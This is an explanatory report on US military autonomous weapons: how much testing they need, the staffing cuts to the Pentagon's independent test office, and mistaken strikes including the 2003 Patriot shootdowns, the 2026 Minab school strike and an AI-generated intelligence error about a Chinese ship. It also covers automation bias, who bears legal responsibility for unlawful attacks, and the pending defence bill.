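In operational testing, soldiers like those who will use the weapon take it on realistic missions while others play the enemy. The enemy side might hide its tanks under nets, park civilian trucks beside them and jam the radio link. If a tired soldier misreads the screen, that counts against the weapon, because the directive's definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines.

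Testers of a weapon that attacks unless its operator stops it must also assess the operator. ARI, the advocacy group, argues that people who supervise fast machines tend to approve whatever the machines propose. A crew in a test probably expects a planted false target and watches for it. The same crew may be less alert weeks into a war, so the test could make supervision look safer than it is.

### Why a missile is easier to test

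An anti-ship missile has to work across a fairly short list of conditions, such as temperature, altitude and sea state. Engineers can test it at the extremes and reasonably assume that it will work in between. But nobody can list everything that a drone searching a town for army trucks may come across, such as buses, ambulances, burnt-out wrecks and trucks under snow.

Testers also can't assume that software which handles two scenes correctly will handle a third that resembles both. Because the software learned its rules from examples, testers can't check them one by one, as they can with Aegis. Instead, they mostly have to show it pictures and see what it does.

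Enemies make testing harder because they can deliberately trigger rare failures. Suppose a certain pattern of stripes makes the software mistake a bus for a missile launcher, and the pattern turns up once in 10,000 flights. Testers would probably never see it, but an enemy who discovered it could paint it on every bus in a city, and the failure rate measured in testing would no longer apply. Senator Gallego warned Hegseth about this kind of trick.

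Test results also apply only to the version of the software that was tested. An update that helps a drone find camouflaged tanks might make it worse at telling tanks from tractors. The Department of Defense's directive therefore requires testers to check that an update has not weakened any critical safety feature. They must also check whether it has added new "operating states" to those the weapon already has, such as searching, waiting for permission or attacking. If an update changes how the weapon can move between states, for example by letting it go from searching to attacking without waiting for permission, the whole weapon may need another operational test.

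A retrained recognition program could change what the drone attacks without changing any of those states. The general rule on updates would still apply, but someone would have to decide how much retesting was "appropriate".

### How many trials would be enough?

Suppose testers want to know how often a drone attacks something its operators did not intend. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly want 95 percent confidence, which means ruling out any rate that would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing such a clean record. The highest rate they cannot rule out is given by:

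(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Testers who run 300 trials without a failure can say the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. They need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that it is below 1 in 1,000.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Cost if each trial destroys a $5,000 drone | Expected failures in 30,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $1.5 million | 300 |
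| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $15 million | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $150 million | 3 |

Even a low failure rate may not be low enough, as the last column shows. If a military used as many autonomous drones as the Drone Dominance Program planned to buy in its first phase, and the failure rate was exactly 1 in 1,000, it should expect about 30 unintended attacks.

A single failure during the trials raises the number needed from 3,000 to about 4,700. Even a drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, three times better than the standard, would have only a 37 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74 percent. A manufacturer would therefore need software roughly ten times better than the standard to be fairly confident of passing.

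Testers can afford to run more trials with cheap drones than with missiles. Firing 3,000 missiles at $2 million each would cost $6 billion, so nobody tests missiles that many times. Running 3,000 trials with $5,000 drones would cost at most $15 million, and probably much less, because testers can fly most trials without a warhead and reuse the drone.

The Pentagon's recent competitions were far smaller. Gauntlet 2 averaged about 81 flights per model. If a model completed 81 flights without a failure, that would show only that its failure rate was below about 3.7 percent, or 1 in 27. The competition compared drones for purchase and was not meant to certify weapons that choose their own targets, but the number of flights suggests how much more testing such weapons would need.

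The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Flying 3,000 times over the same three trucks in a desert would reveal very little about how the weapon performs in a town. Testing in mixed conditions helps, but the overall result can hide a weakness in one of them. If 30 of the 3,000 flights take place in snow and none fail, that shows only that the failure rate in snow is below about 10 percent.

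### What simulation and limits can do

In simulation, engineers can fly a drone through thousands of missions overnight, vary the weather and the enemy's jamming, and repeat the missions after an update. The Department of Defense's directive requires testers to use such automated tools whenever feasible.

Simulation is most useful for finding failures. If a simulated drone attacks a school bus at dusk, testers can park a bus on the range at dusk and see whether the real drone does the same. But a simulation includes only what its programmers put into it. If they never modelled mud on the camera lens, even a million flights without a failure won't show how the drone performs with a muddy lens. Engineers can check it against real flights, but a close match in the desert is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate for a forest.

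Limits on where and when a weapon may operate more directly reduce the testing needed. A drone that may attack only large ships, in one stretch of open sea, during one hour, will meet fewer confusing objects than a drone over a town. Testers then have fewer situations to cover, and more of those situations resemble each other.

A limit can also act as a separate safeguard. Suppose a drone's software picks a wrong target once in 100 flights, and a second program, which cancels attacks outside a set area, fails to stop one in ten of those mistakes. The drone would then make one unintended attack in 1,000 flights. Testers could support the two separate figures with about 300 and 30 failure-free trials, instead of 3,000 for the complete drone, though with somewhat less confidence in the combined result.

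This saving disappears if the same problem defeats both programs. An enemy who feeds the drone false satellite signals could send it to the wrong place and also make the safeguard register it as still inside the permitted area. Tests of the limits also can't show who will be in the area when the drone is used. A fishing boat, for example, may enter after the commander has approved the area.

### What went wrong in US tests

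The best-documented American accidents involve drone boats. Before the July 2025 collision with a stalled boat off California, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized its support boat. A person familiar with the tests told Reuters that software failures and human error caused both accidents, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract with one of those suppliers, L3Harris.

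The Wall Street Journal reported another failure, from a Navy exercise in May 2025. More than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their instructions and idled. Idling was a fail-safe meant to prevent more dangerous behavior, but a boat that stops among moving vessels is also a hazard, as the July collision showed.

These boat accidents suggest that a weapon can fail where one company's product connects to another's, even if each company has tested its own part thoroughly. The Pentagon wants a single program to direct drones from many manufacturers, which would create many more of these connections. The Pentagon would have to test the combinations and retest them whenever a supplier updated its software. The accidents don't show how well software chooses targets, because none of the boats attacked the wrong one.

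The tests exposed these faults before the boats were used in combat. Whether the Pentagon learns from such accidents depends partly on having people who can insist on repairs and retesting.

### The Pentagon's independent test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is largely responsible for overseeing weapons testing, though the services run most of their own tests. The director's office approves the test plans for major weapons, judges the results and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had not had proper operational testing, including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. This history comes from an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

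On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, ended its contractor support and put its senior civilian leaders on leave. To justify the changes, he wrote in the memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

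The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the results for Congress a year later. The totals below come from adding up the posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| The four teams that oversee weapons | 62 | 17 | 28 |
| Land and expeditionary team alone | 19 | 4 | 5 |

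The office had therefore regained some posts by January, but it still had only about half as many as before. The lawmakers' letter gives the original number as 126, as Scanlon did in July, and that figure may include posts that GAO's table leaves out.

The number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 budget year to 173 in 2025, but not by enough to make up for the lost staff. The weapons teams had about four programmes per post before the cut and about ten after it. By January they had about six, if the number of programmes stayed the same. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when the Pentagon halted a support contract.

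Hegseth's case has some merit. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, and former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* said a smaller office could speed up fielding. Another season of trials may delay a drone until the enemy has learned to jam it. But the officials also warned that the Pentagon would lose independent oversight. Hegseth's memo gives no example of a weapon the office had delayed unnecessarily, and Senator Warren's office complained in a letter that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts.

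The cuts also conflict with Hegseth's plans for drones. Under Directive 3000.09, the office decides which data to collect after a weapon's first operational tests and how to retest new operating states. If companies update their software every few weeks, the office will have to make those decisions much more often.

The Pentagon now wants to cut the office's budget by two-thirds in the 2027 budget year, according to the Arms Control Association. It does not appear to have published separate reasons. Congress responded to the 2025 cuts with a law requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. The lawmakers say the Pentagon is not meeting that requirement. The Pentagon asked for the cut before the office had finished analysing how many people its work needs, and that analysis was still under way in June.

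The office may give cheap drones little attention. The directive requires realistic tests for every autonomous weapon, but the office approves test plans only for major programmes and others it selects. In February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the "middle tier", a faster buying route for prototypes and weapons that are nearly ready. Some of the office's staff worry that the services could choose this route to avoid certain operational tests.

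Outsiders can also see less of the results. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. The law requires an unclassified version, and the lawmakers have asked Hegseth to restore the reports.

### Test powers for a drone command

The Senate Armed Services Committee would give its proposed robotics command "special test and evaluation authorities", DefenseScoop reported in June. Neither the committee's staff nor its summary seems to have explained publicly what those powers are.

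They could help if they gave the command priority on test ranges or made realistic jamming easier to arrange. Jamming trials inside the United States need careful coordination because they can disrupt airliners and mobile phones. A command with its own drone units could also test weapons from several services together, which might have revealed the boats' communication problems sooner.

The powers would be more troubling if they let the command approve its own test plans or skip the independent office. A commander under pressure to deliver drones quickly would then decide how hard to look for faults. The same bill would set detailed test standards and make the independent office responsible for ensuring that weapons meet them, which suggests the senators don't intend to give the command that freedom. But the office would need enough staff to check the weapons.

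It is unclear whether Hegseth wants special testing powers for AUTOWARCOM. Vincent described planned talks with Congress about buying authority and powers like those of a military service, but did not mention testing.

### Testing on the battlefield

Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense told Turse that Hegseth's suggestion of testing weapons on the battlefield whenever feasible would mean "deploying untested autonomous weapons" in combat. That goes further than Hegseth's reported remarks, since he could have meant combat trials as a final stage after tests at home, and no public order has removed the directive's testing requirements. But Murphy's concern is reasonable because the Pentagon is cutting the office that would check whether the earlier tests were good enough.

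Hegseth's July 2025 memo was more cautious. It allowed colonels to test autonomous small drones only if the drones were non-lethal and the tests took place in "controlled environments" and were coordinated with the base commander, according to the Department of Defense.

The argument for combat trials comes mainly from Ukraine, where crews report problems to engineers who can quickly send back an improved drone. Vincent reported that Hegseth wants Americans to "learn, adapt, and rapidly iterate" in the same way. According to an opening statement at a May hearing of a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) subcommittee, Ukraine had cut the time from innovation to battlefield use "from months to minutes". A few minutes might be enough to change a radio frequency, but not to retrain and properly test recognition software.

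Combat immediately exposes some faults, such as a video link that fails under Russian jamming, which no test range can fully reproduce. But a crew may never learn what an autonomous drone attacked, so combat is a poor way to detect the most dangerous fault, attacking the wrong target. After the reported test near Bakhmut, Ukrainian crews could only infer what their drones had hit. Testers on a range, by contrast, know what every object is before the drone arrives.

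Testing a drone in combat can also harm people if it attacks the wrong target, whereas the same mistake on a test range might damage an empty bus. If a drone attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 flights, 3,000 combat uses should produce about three such attacks, or about 30 if the true rate turns out to be 1 in 100.

Ukraine's defence ministry held trials of targeting software before recommending any for purchase, so the country's experience does not support skipping ordinary tests. Ukraine is also fighting for survival on its own territory, so it may accept risks that would be hard to justify for an American operation.

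The Pentagon could test targeting software in combat without letting it choose whom to attack. An operator would select the target as usual while the drone's software recorded which target it would have chosen. Self-driving car companies use a similar method called "shadow mode". After several thousand flights, engineers could compare the software's choices with the operators' and study every disagreement. However, an attack drone destroys itself, so it would have to transmit the record before impact. Jamming would block many of those transmissions, and engineers would lose the records of the flights most like those on which the software would have to work without an operator.

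## What has gone wrong with automated targeting, and who is held responsible?

In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In 2026, US missiles hit a school in Iran, and a chatbot's mistake nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. No drone chose its own target in any of these cases, and people could have stopped all of them. They are therefore better evidence of what happens when people rely on software to identify targets than the disputed autonomous strikes in Ukraine are.

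### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Its software classifies each object by speed, height and flight path, and checks whether it answers a coded identification signal. The crew can approve each launch or let the battery fire on its own in automatic mode.

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq when an air-defence battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. To the battery's crew, they seemed to be under attack. The aircraft did not answer the identification signal, and the crew fired, killing both airmen.

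A British board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, when they could have been limited to the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor link to headquarters. They had also learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

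On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The software had tracked his aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to later accounts, an officer told the battery to ready its launchers but did not intend it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It judged that Patriot had hit eight of the nine Iraqi missiles it engaged and had probably hit the ninth. But with up to 60 Patriot units in the region and 41,000 allied flights, there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a one-in-a-million fault could kill people. The board wanted operators to have more control, although it accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system.

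### The strike on the school in Minab

Missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The provincial governor said they struck at around 10:45 a.m. (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy, in a building that had once been part of the base. A United Nations mission later counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182, including 168 children.

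The mistake seems to have begun years earlier. Defense Intelligence Agency data still showed the building as part of the base, although an analyst had reportedly questioned this as early as 2019, according to a July letter to Hegseth from Senator Kaine's office (2026). The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school, and describes flaws in the agency's target database and delays in replacing it. The analyst's doubt could therefore have been recorded without reaching the people who approved the strike.

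The Pentagon's software may have flagged old intelligence before the Minab school strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes alerts, built into the platform for preparing targets, that prompted users to recheck old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency" because they needed targets quickly at the start of the war.

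The military completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible, according to CNN's Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In the third stage, analysts normally review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence, but nobody had ordered it as of early July. One US official told Cohen that a separate independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Another source said the two could have gone ahead together.

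The independent investigator reportedly submitted a report to Central Command in April. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that it would not be released until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to Bloomberg, as cited in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released the findings on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), and does not appear to have done so since. Trump has said that he doesn't think "there can be a conclusive report".

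### What is known about Maven's role

The software company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the targeting software the US military used in the war with Iran. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began with software for recognising objects in video. Critics blamed AI for the Minab strike almost immediately, partly because the public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was at its height.

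Several news organisations have reported that Maven helped prepare the targets for the opening attacks, in which US forces struck about 1,000 sites in a day. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the school site itself. Bloomberg also reported that officials involved in the unpublished review blamed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises those findings, but its headline makes AI sound like the only cause.

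Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Albergotti reached a similar conclusion in March in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), based on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If Maven received a record that listed the building as part of a naval base and then recommended the base, the software may have worked as its makers intended and still helped turn an old error into a missile strike. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that Palantir later changed the system so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations. The change suggests that the earlier version could have done more to check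 the intelligence, though it isn't an admission of fault.

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | Well supported by the military's early assessment, as described by CNN's sources, though the government has not formally accepted responsibility |
| Old intelligence listed the building as military | Well supported by several reports that cite US officials |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Anonymous sources allege it |
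| Maven helped prepare the first day's targets | Widely reported |
| Maven recommended the school site | Bloomberg reports it; no published finding confirms it |
| Anthropic's Claude, which ran inside Maven, had a part in this strike | Unknown |

The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

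It is also unclear when the school was added to the target list. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* notes that officials added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war, but they had been preparing targets in Iran for years. If the school was an old entry, people may have selected it before Maven was in wide use. Investigators could settle this by publishing the date it was added and the name of the program, if any, that moved it onto the list for 28 February.

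### The Chinese ship

An intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026 wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapon. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

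Commanders treated it as they would any other report. They had aircraft in the air and armed personnel preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. The ship continued its voyage. CNN could not establish what it was carrying.

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is a guess about how China would have reacted, though boarding the ship would have caused a serious dispute. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the sources also said similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common rules for catching them. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, so all of this rests on anonymous accounts.

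The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first, because the standard format made a chatbot's answer look as if a trained person had weighed the evidence. People are more likely to question an answer when they know it came from a chatbot. If each AI-generated claim had been labeled and linked to the original intercept or document, a commander's staff could have checked it before anyone launched an aircraft.

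### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, as the Tornado's attackers did, or to miss a problem the machine has not flagged.

For *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid and some without. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to mention, compared with 97 percent for students working without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although they had been told that the instruments were reliable.

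More recent experiments use AI. In January 2026, researchers at the Wharton business school described "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt a chatbot's answer with little scrutiny. In one experiment, access to a chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) also cites a Princeton paper on chatbots that tend to agree with their users. The Princeton researchers compared the effect to seeing confirmatory evidence, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth".

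Few of these participants were soldiers, and none risked killing anyone. Trained officers may be more careful, but in a war they also have less time. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) is probably the closest test to a military decision. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly wary of its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on AI could therefore make soldiers trust it too much.

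To see what this means for a large target list, suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets and 1 percent are wrong:

1,000 × 0.01 = 10 wrong targets

If reviewers reject only about 35 percent of wrong advice, as the students did, six or seven of the ten wrong targets will remain on the list. If they have a recent satellite image of each site and reject 90 percent, one will remain. The student figure is only an illustration, but the comparison shows why reviewers need information that did not come from the software, since a second officer who reads the same out-of-date file adds very little to the check.

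The Minab and Chinese-ship cases fit this pattern only partly. Keating considers the ship a textbook case of automation bias, which is a fair description of the analyst. But the commanders may not have known AI was involved, so they were probably trusting a familiar kind of document. At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, the commanders ignored a machine's warning, which is almost the opposite of deferring to it. Both groups of commanders seem to have wanted to act quickly, and the software gave them a basis for doing so.

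### Does a human in the loop remove the risk?

Keating argues that it doesn't, because the people who work with AI may be a bigger danger than the AI itself. Human approval was part of the process in all three American cases, except perhaps at the moment the second Patriot fired. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that "we always had bad intel officers", but that AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see where their information came from.

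The Israeli army's use of an AI system called Lavender in Gaza is a larger but disputed example. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, drawing on six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that staff often approved targets Lavender suggested after about 20 seconds, although the system was wrong in around 10 percent of cases. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, the Israeli military called the figures "baseless in fact" and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

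Soldiers who defend human judgment have often seen it fail first-hand. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. He authorised his men to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

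Ramos accepts that AI might have detected a contradiction he missed. He still thinks a person should make the decision in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He argues that software matches images to patterns, while a soldier infers what someone intends. He is more open to autonomous weapons in simpler settings, such as the open sea or controlled airspace.

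His distinction is useful, but the Patriot cases make it less reassuring. The software mistook two aircraft for missiles even in the sky, which he considers an easier environment for machines. His own experience also shows that several human sources can agree and be wrong. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported that the airliner was descending towards them, but the ship's Aegis system had recorded it climbing, and the crew might have held fire if they had trusted the system more.

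Pentagon data published in 2024 support Ramos on the ground. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, according to Air Force Times. The figures describe older software, so the difference may now be smaller. They also compare people and software separately, but the military needs to know how well people perform when checking the software.

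The best argument for keeping a person in the decision is that they can notice something nobody designed the machine to look for. Stanislav Petrov did this in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported American missiles and he correctly judged the report a false alarm. He had reasons for doubt from outside the system, which a reviewer with two seconds and one picture will rarely have.

The Cove proposes ways to protect that role. An operator would read out the software's recommendation, its confidence score and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. A military lawyer would ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". In the article's example, the commander has 90 seconds and the lawyer has 30. A commander who can't get an answer in that time should usually wait, unless waiting would put other people in serious danger.

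### Who answers in law

Four parties might have to answer for an unlawful attack, and each is answerable in a different way.

| Party | Basis of responsibility | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The state | It answers for violations by its armed forces, even if no individual is guilty of a crime | Victims often have no court that can hear their claim |
| The commander | Must take feasible steps to verify targets, and must prevent or punish subordinates' crimes | Courts rarely treat an honest mistake as a crime |
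| The operator | Answers for their own acts under criminal and military law | May have had little time or information |
| The maker | May be liable for a defective product | US courts give military contractors strong protection |

In the *Vincennes* case, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families, without accepting legal liability. Families had also sued the government and companies that helped build Aegis, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, largely because American law bars claims that arise from combat. A family from Minab who sued the Pentagon or Palantir in an American court would probably face the same obstacle.

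Commanders are judged by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, so CNN's report about the warnings matters. A commander who never saw that the Minab intelligence was old may have made an honest mistake, but one who saw the warning and overrode it to save time took a known risk and would have to explain why the strike could not wait for a new satellite image.

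Even then, a prosecution is far from certain. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded the crew had not known the building was a hospital. The UN mission found grounds to believe the Minab strike was a war crime, EconoTimes reports, but a fact-finding mission can't convict anyone. The United States is not a member of the International Criminal Court.

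Military law includes lesser charges, such as dereliction of duty, which covers negligence and does not require intent to kill civilians. An official who knowingly left a false record in a target database might also face discipline. NSPM-11 adds little because its accountability clause covers matters such as censorship and surveillance rather than civilians in a war zone.

### The responsibility gap

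Some lawyers and philosophers argue that autonomous weapons could create a "responsibility gap", in which no person is properly to blame for an unlawful death. In such a case, the programmer did not choose the victim, the commander did not expect the attack, and a machine cannot be put on trial.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz bases his version on criminal intent. International criminal law generally requires a person to have intended a crime or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. If jamming cuts off a drone, only the instructions it received before launch can show what its users intended, and it may be impossible to establish afterwards what its camera recorded. He thinks a commander whose drone unforeseeably kills someone in those conditions is unlikely to be prosecuted.

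Other lawyers reply that a court can judge the commander's decision to launch that weapon in that place. They argue that someone who releases a drone over a town, knowing that it often mistakes buses for army trucks, is still to blame when it selects a bus as its target. The law of war already prohibits attacks with weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military target, so on this view a weapon's unpredictability makes the decision to launch it worse.

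This reply is convincing when the commander knows about the danger, and weaker when the danger is small or hidden. Take a drone that attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 flights:

- If the commander knows the rate and sends it over open desert, the decision may be reasonable, and a death may be a tragic accident, as it can be with an ordinary bomb that goes off course.
- If the commander knows the rate and sends it over a crowded market, the decision could be reckless, though some courts require more than recklessness for a war crime.
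- If the true rate is 1 in 20 and the testers never found out, the commander may have acted reasonably on false information.

In the last case, responsibility should move to the people who tested and approved the drone. Criminal law handles this badly because each official may have made only a small mistake, so autonomy may leave a gap in criminal punishment. The state would still be responsible, and it could pay compensation and withdraw the weapon without proof of anyone's intent, though someone would have to be able to make it meet these obligations.

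Good records would narrow the gap. If the military kept the commander's instructions, the software version and the test results, investigators could at least establish what people knew before launch, even when jamming or the explosion destroyed the drone's own data. They could then distinguish a commander who ignored a known fault from one whose superiors had concealed it.

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) argues that the debate focuses too much on legal compliance. In her account, responsibility means answering to the people an action affects and treating them as human beings rather than data points. The families in Minab still have no official explanation of the strike. A prosecution might not give them one, but a published account of who approved the target, and on what information, would.

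### Fewer people to prevent and investigate mistakes

The Pentagon has weakened several bodies that could produce such an account. In 2022, after a series of mistaken strikes, it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. Staff would map where civilians lived, help commanders plan around them and investigate afterwards. Congress also wrote a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law to support this work.

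Hegseth sharply scaled back the civilian-protection office soon after he took over in 2025, according to NPR (2026). Critics of the 2022 plan had argued that the military already followed the law of war and that extra reviews made it less effective in battle, according to a separate Newswav article. Some reviews may well have been redundant, but civilian mapping is meant to check such things as whether a building near a naval base has become a school. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed staffing cuts among the causes of the strike. A fully staffed office might still have missed this error, since analysts had missed it for years before the cuts.

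In February 2025 Hegseth also removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and Air Force and set out to replace the Navy's. These officers, called judge advocates general, lead the lawyers who advise commanders on whether an attack is legal. Hegseth said he did not want them to be "roadblocks" to orders from the president. That September he approved sending up to 600 military lawyers to serve temporarily as immigration judges.

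A defense secretary is entitled to choose his senior advisers. There is no public evidence that a lawyer objected to the Minab target, and a lawyer working from the same outdated file would probably have approved it. The dismissals matter more when a lawyer does see a problem, because officers who watched their superiors lose their jobs may be slower to raise it.

Intelligence analysts may have learned a similar lesson. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that US strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear programme, which contradicted Trump, and the agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Leaders held back the agency's full review of the Minab strike, and one of Cohen's sources said they did not want a repeat. Central Command also restricted access to interviews with people involved in the strike, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not easily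 learn from them.

Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. The Decoder reports that experts hope for a program that compares each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flags differences for a person to review. Such a program could check thousands of sites and catch a school that an old database lists as a barracks, but it would work less well where public maps are also out of date. In the Minab case, according to CNN's sources, the warnings were already on the screen, so Central Command may also need a rule that nobody can approve a flagged target until someone has checked it.

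## What would Congress and the United Nations change?

Congress could turn some of these missing safeguards into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, that would require records of how autonomous weapons choose their targets and a central register of their failures. It would also bar the Pentagon from letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But the bill contains broad exceptions, and Congress had not passed the final version by 9 December. International rules are further away. In November governments agreed to spend two years drafting them, without deciding whether they would be binding.

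### Where the NDAA stands

The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, but the committee's bill was still the only Senate version that Cooper and Burke (2026) could compare it with in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

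The House Armed Services Committee released a final text of the FY2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) on 8 December. It runs to 4,110 pages, and the House Rules Committee planned to consider it the next day, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). The House was treating it as a separate bill, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a new stopgap spending bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961, so this one will probably become law too. The bill authorises $1.15 trillion but leaves out the extra $350 billion the White House wanted, as *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* (Carter, 2026) also notes.

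It was still unclear on 9 December whether the provision for a new drone command had survived. Smith's early account deals mainly with space programmes and mentions neither the command nor the rules on autonomous weapons. The opening titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include related sections on test corridors for small drones, autonomy requirements for drone boats, and the "availability of annual reports" from the Pentagon's independent test office. The Pentagon had taken the office's past reports off its website.

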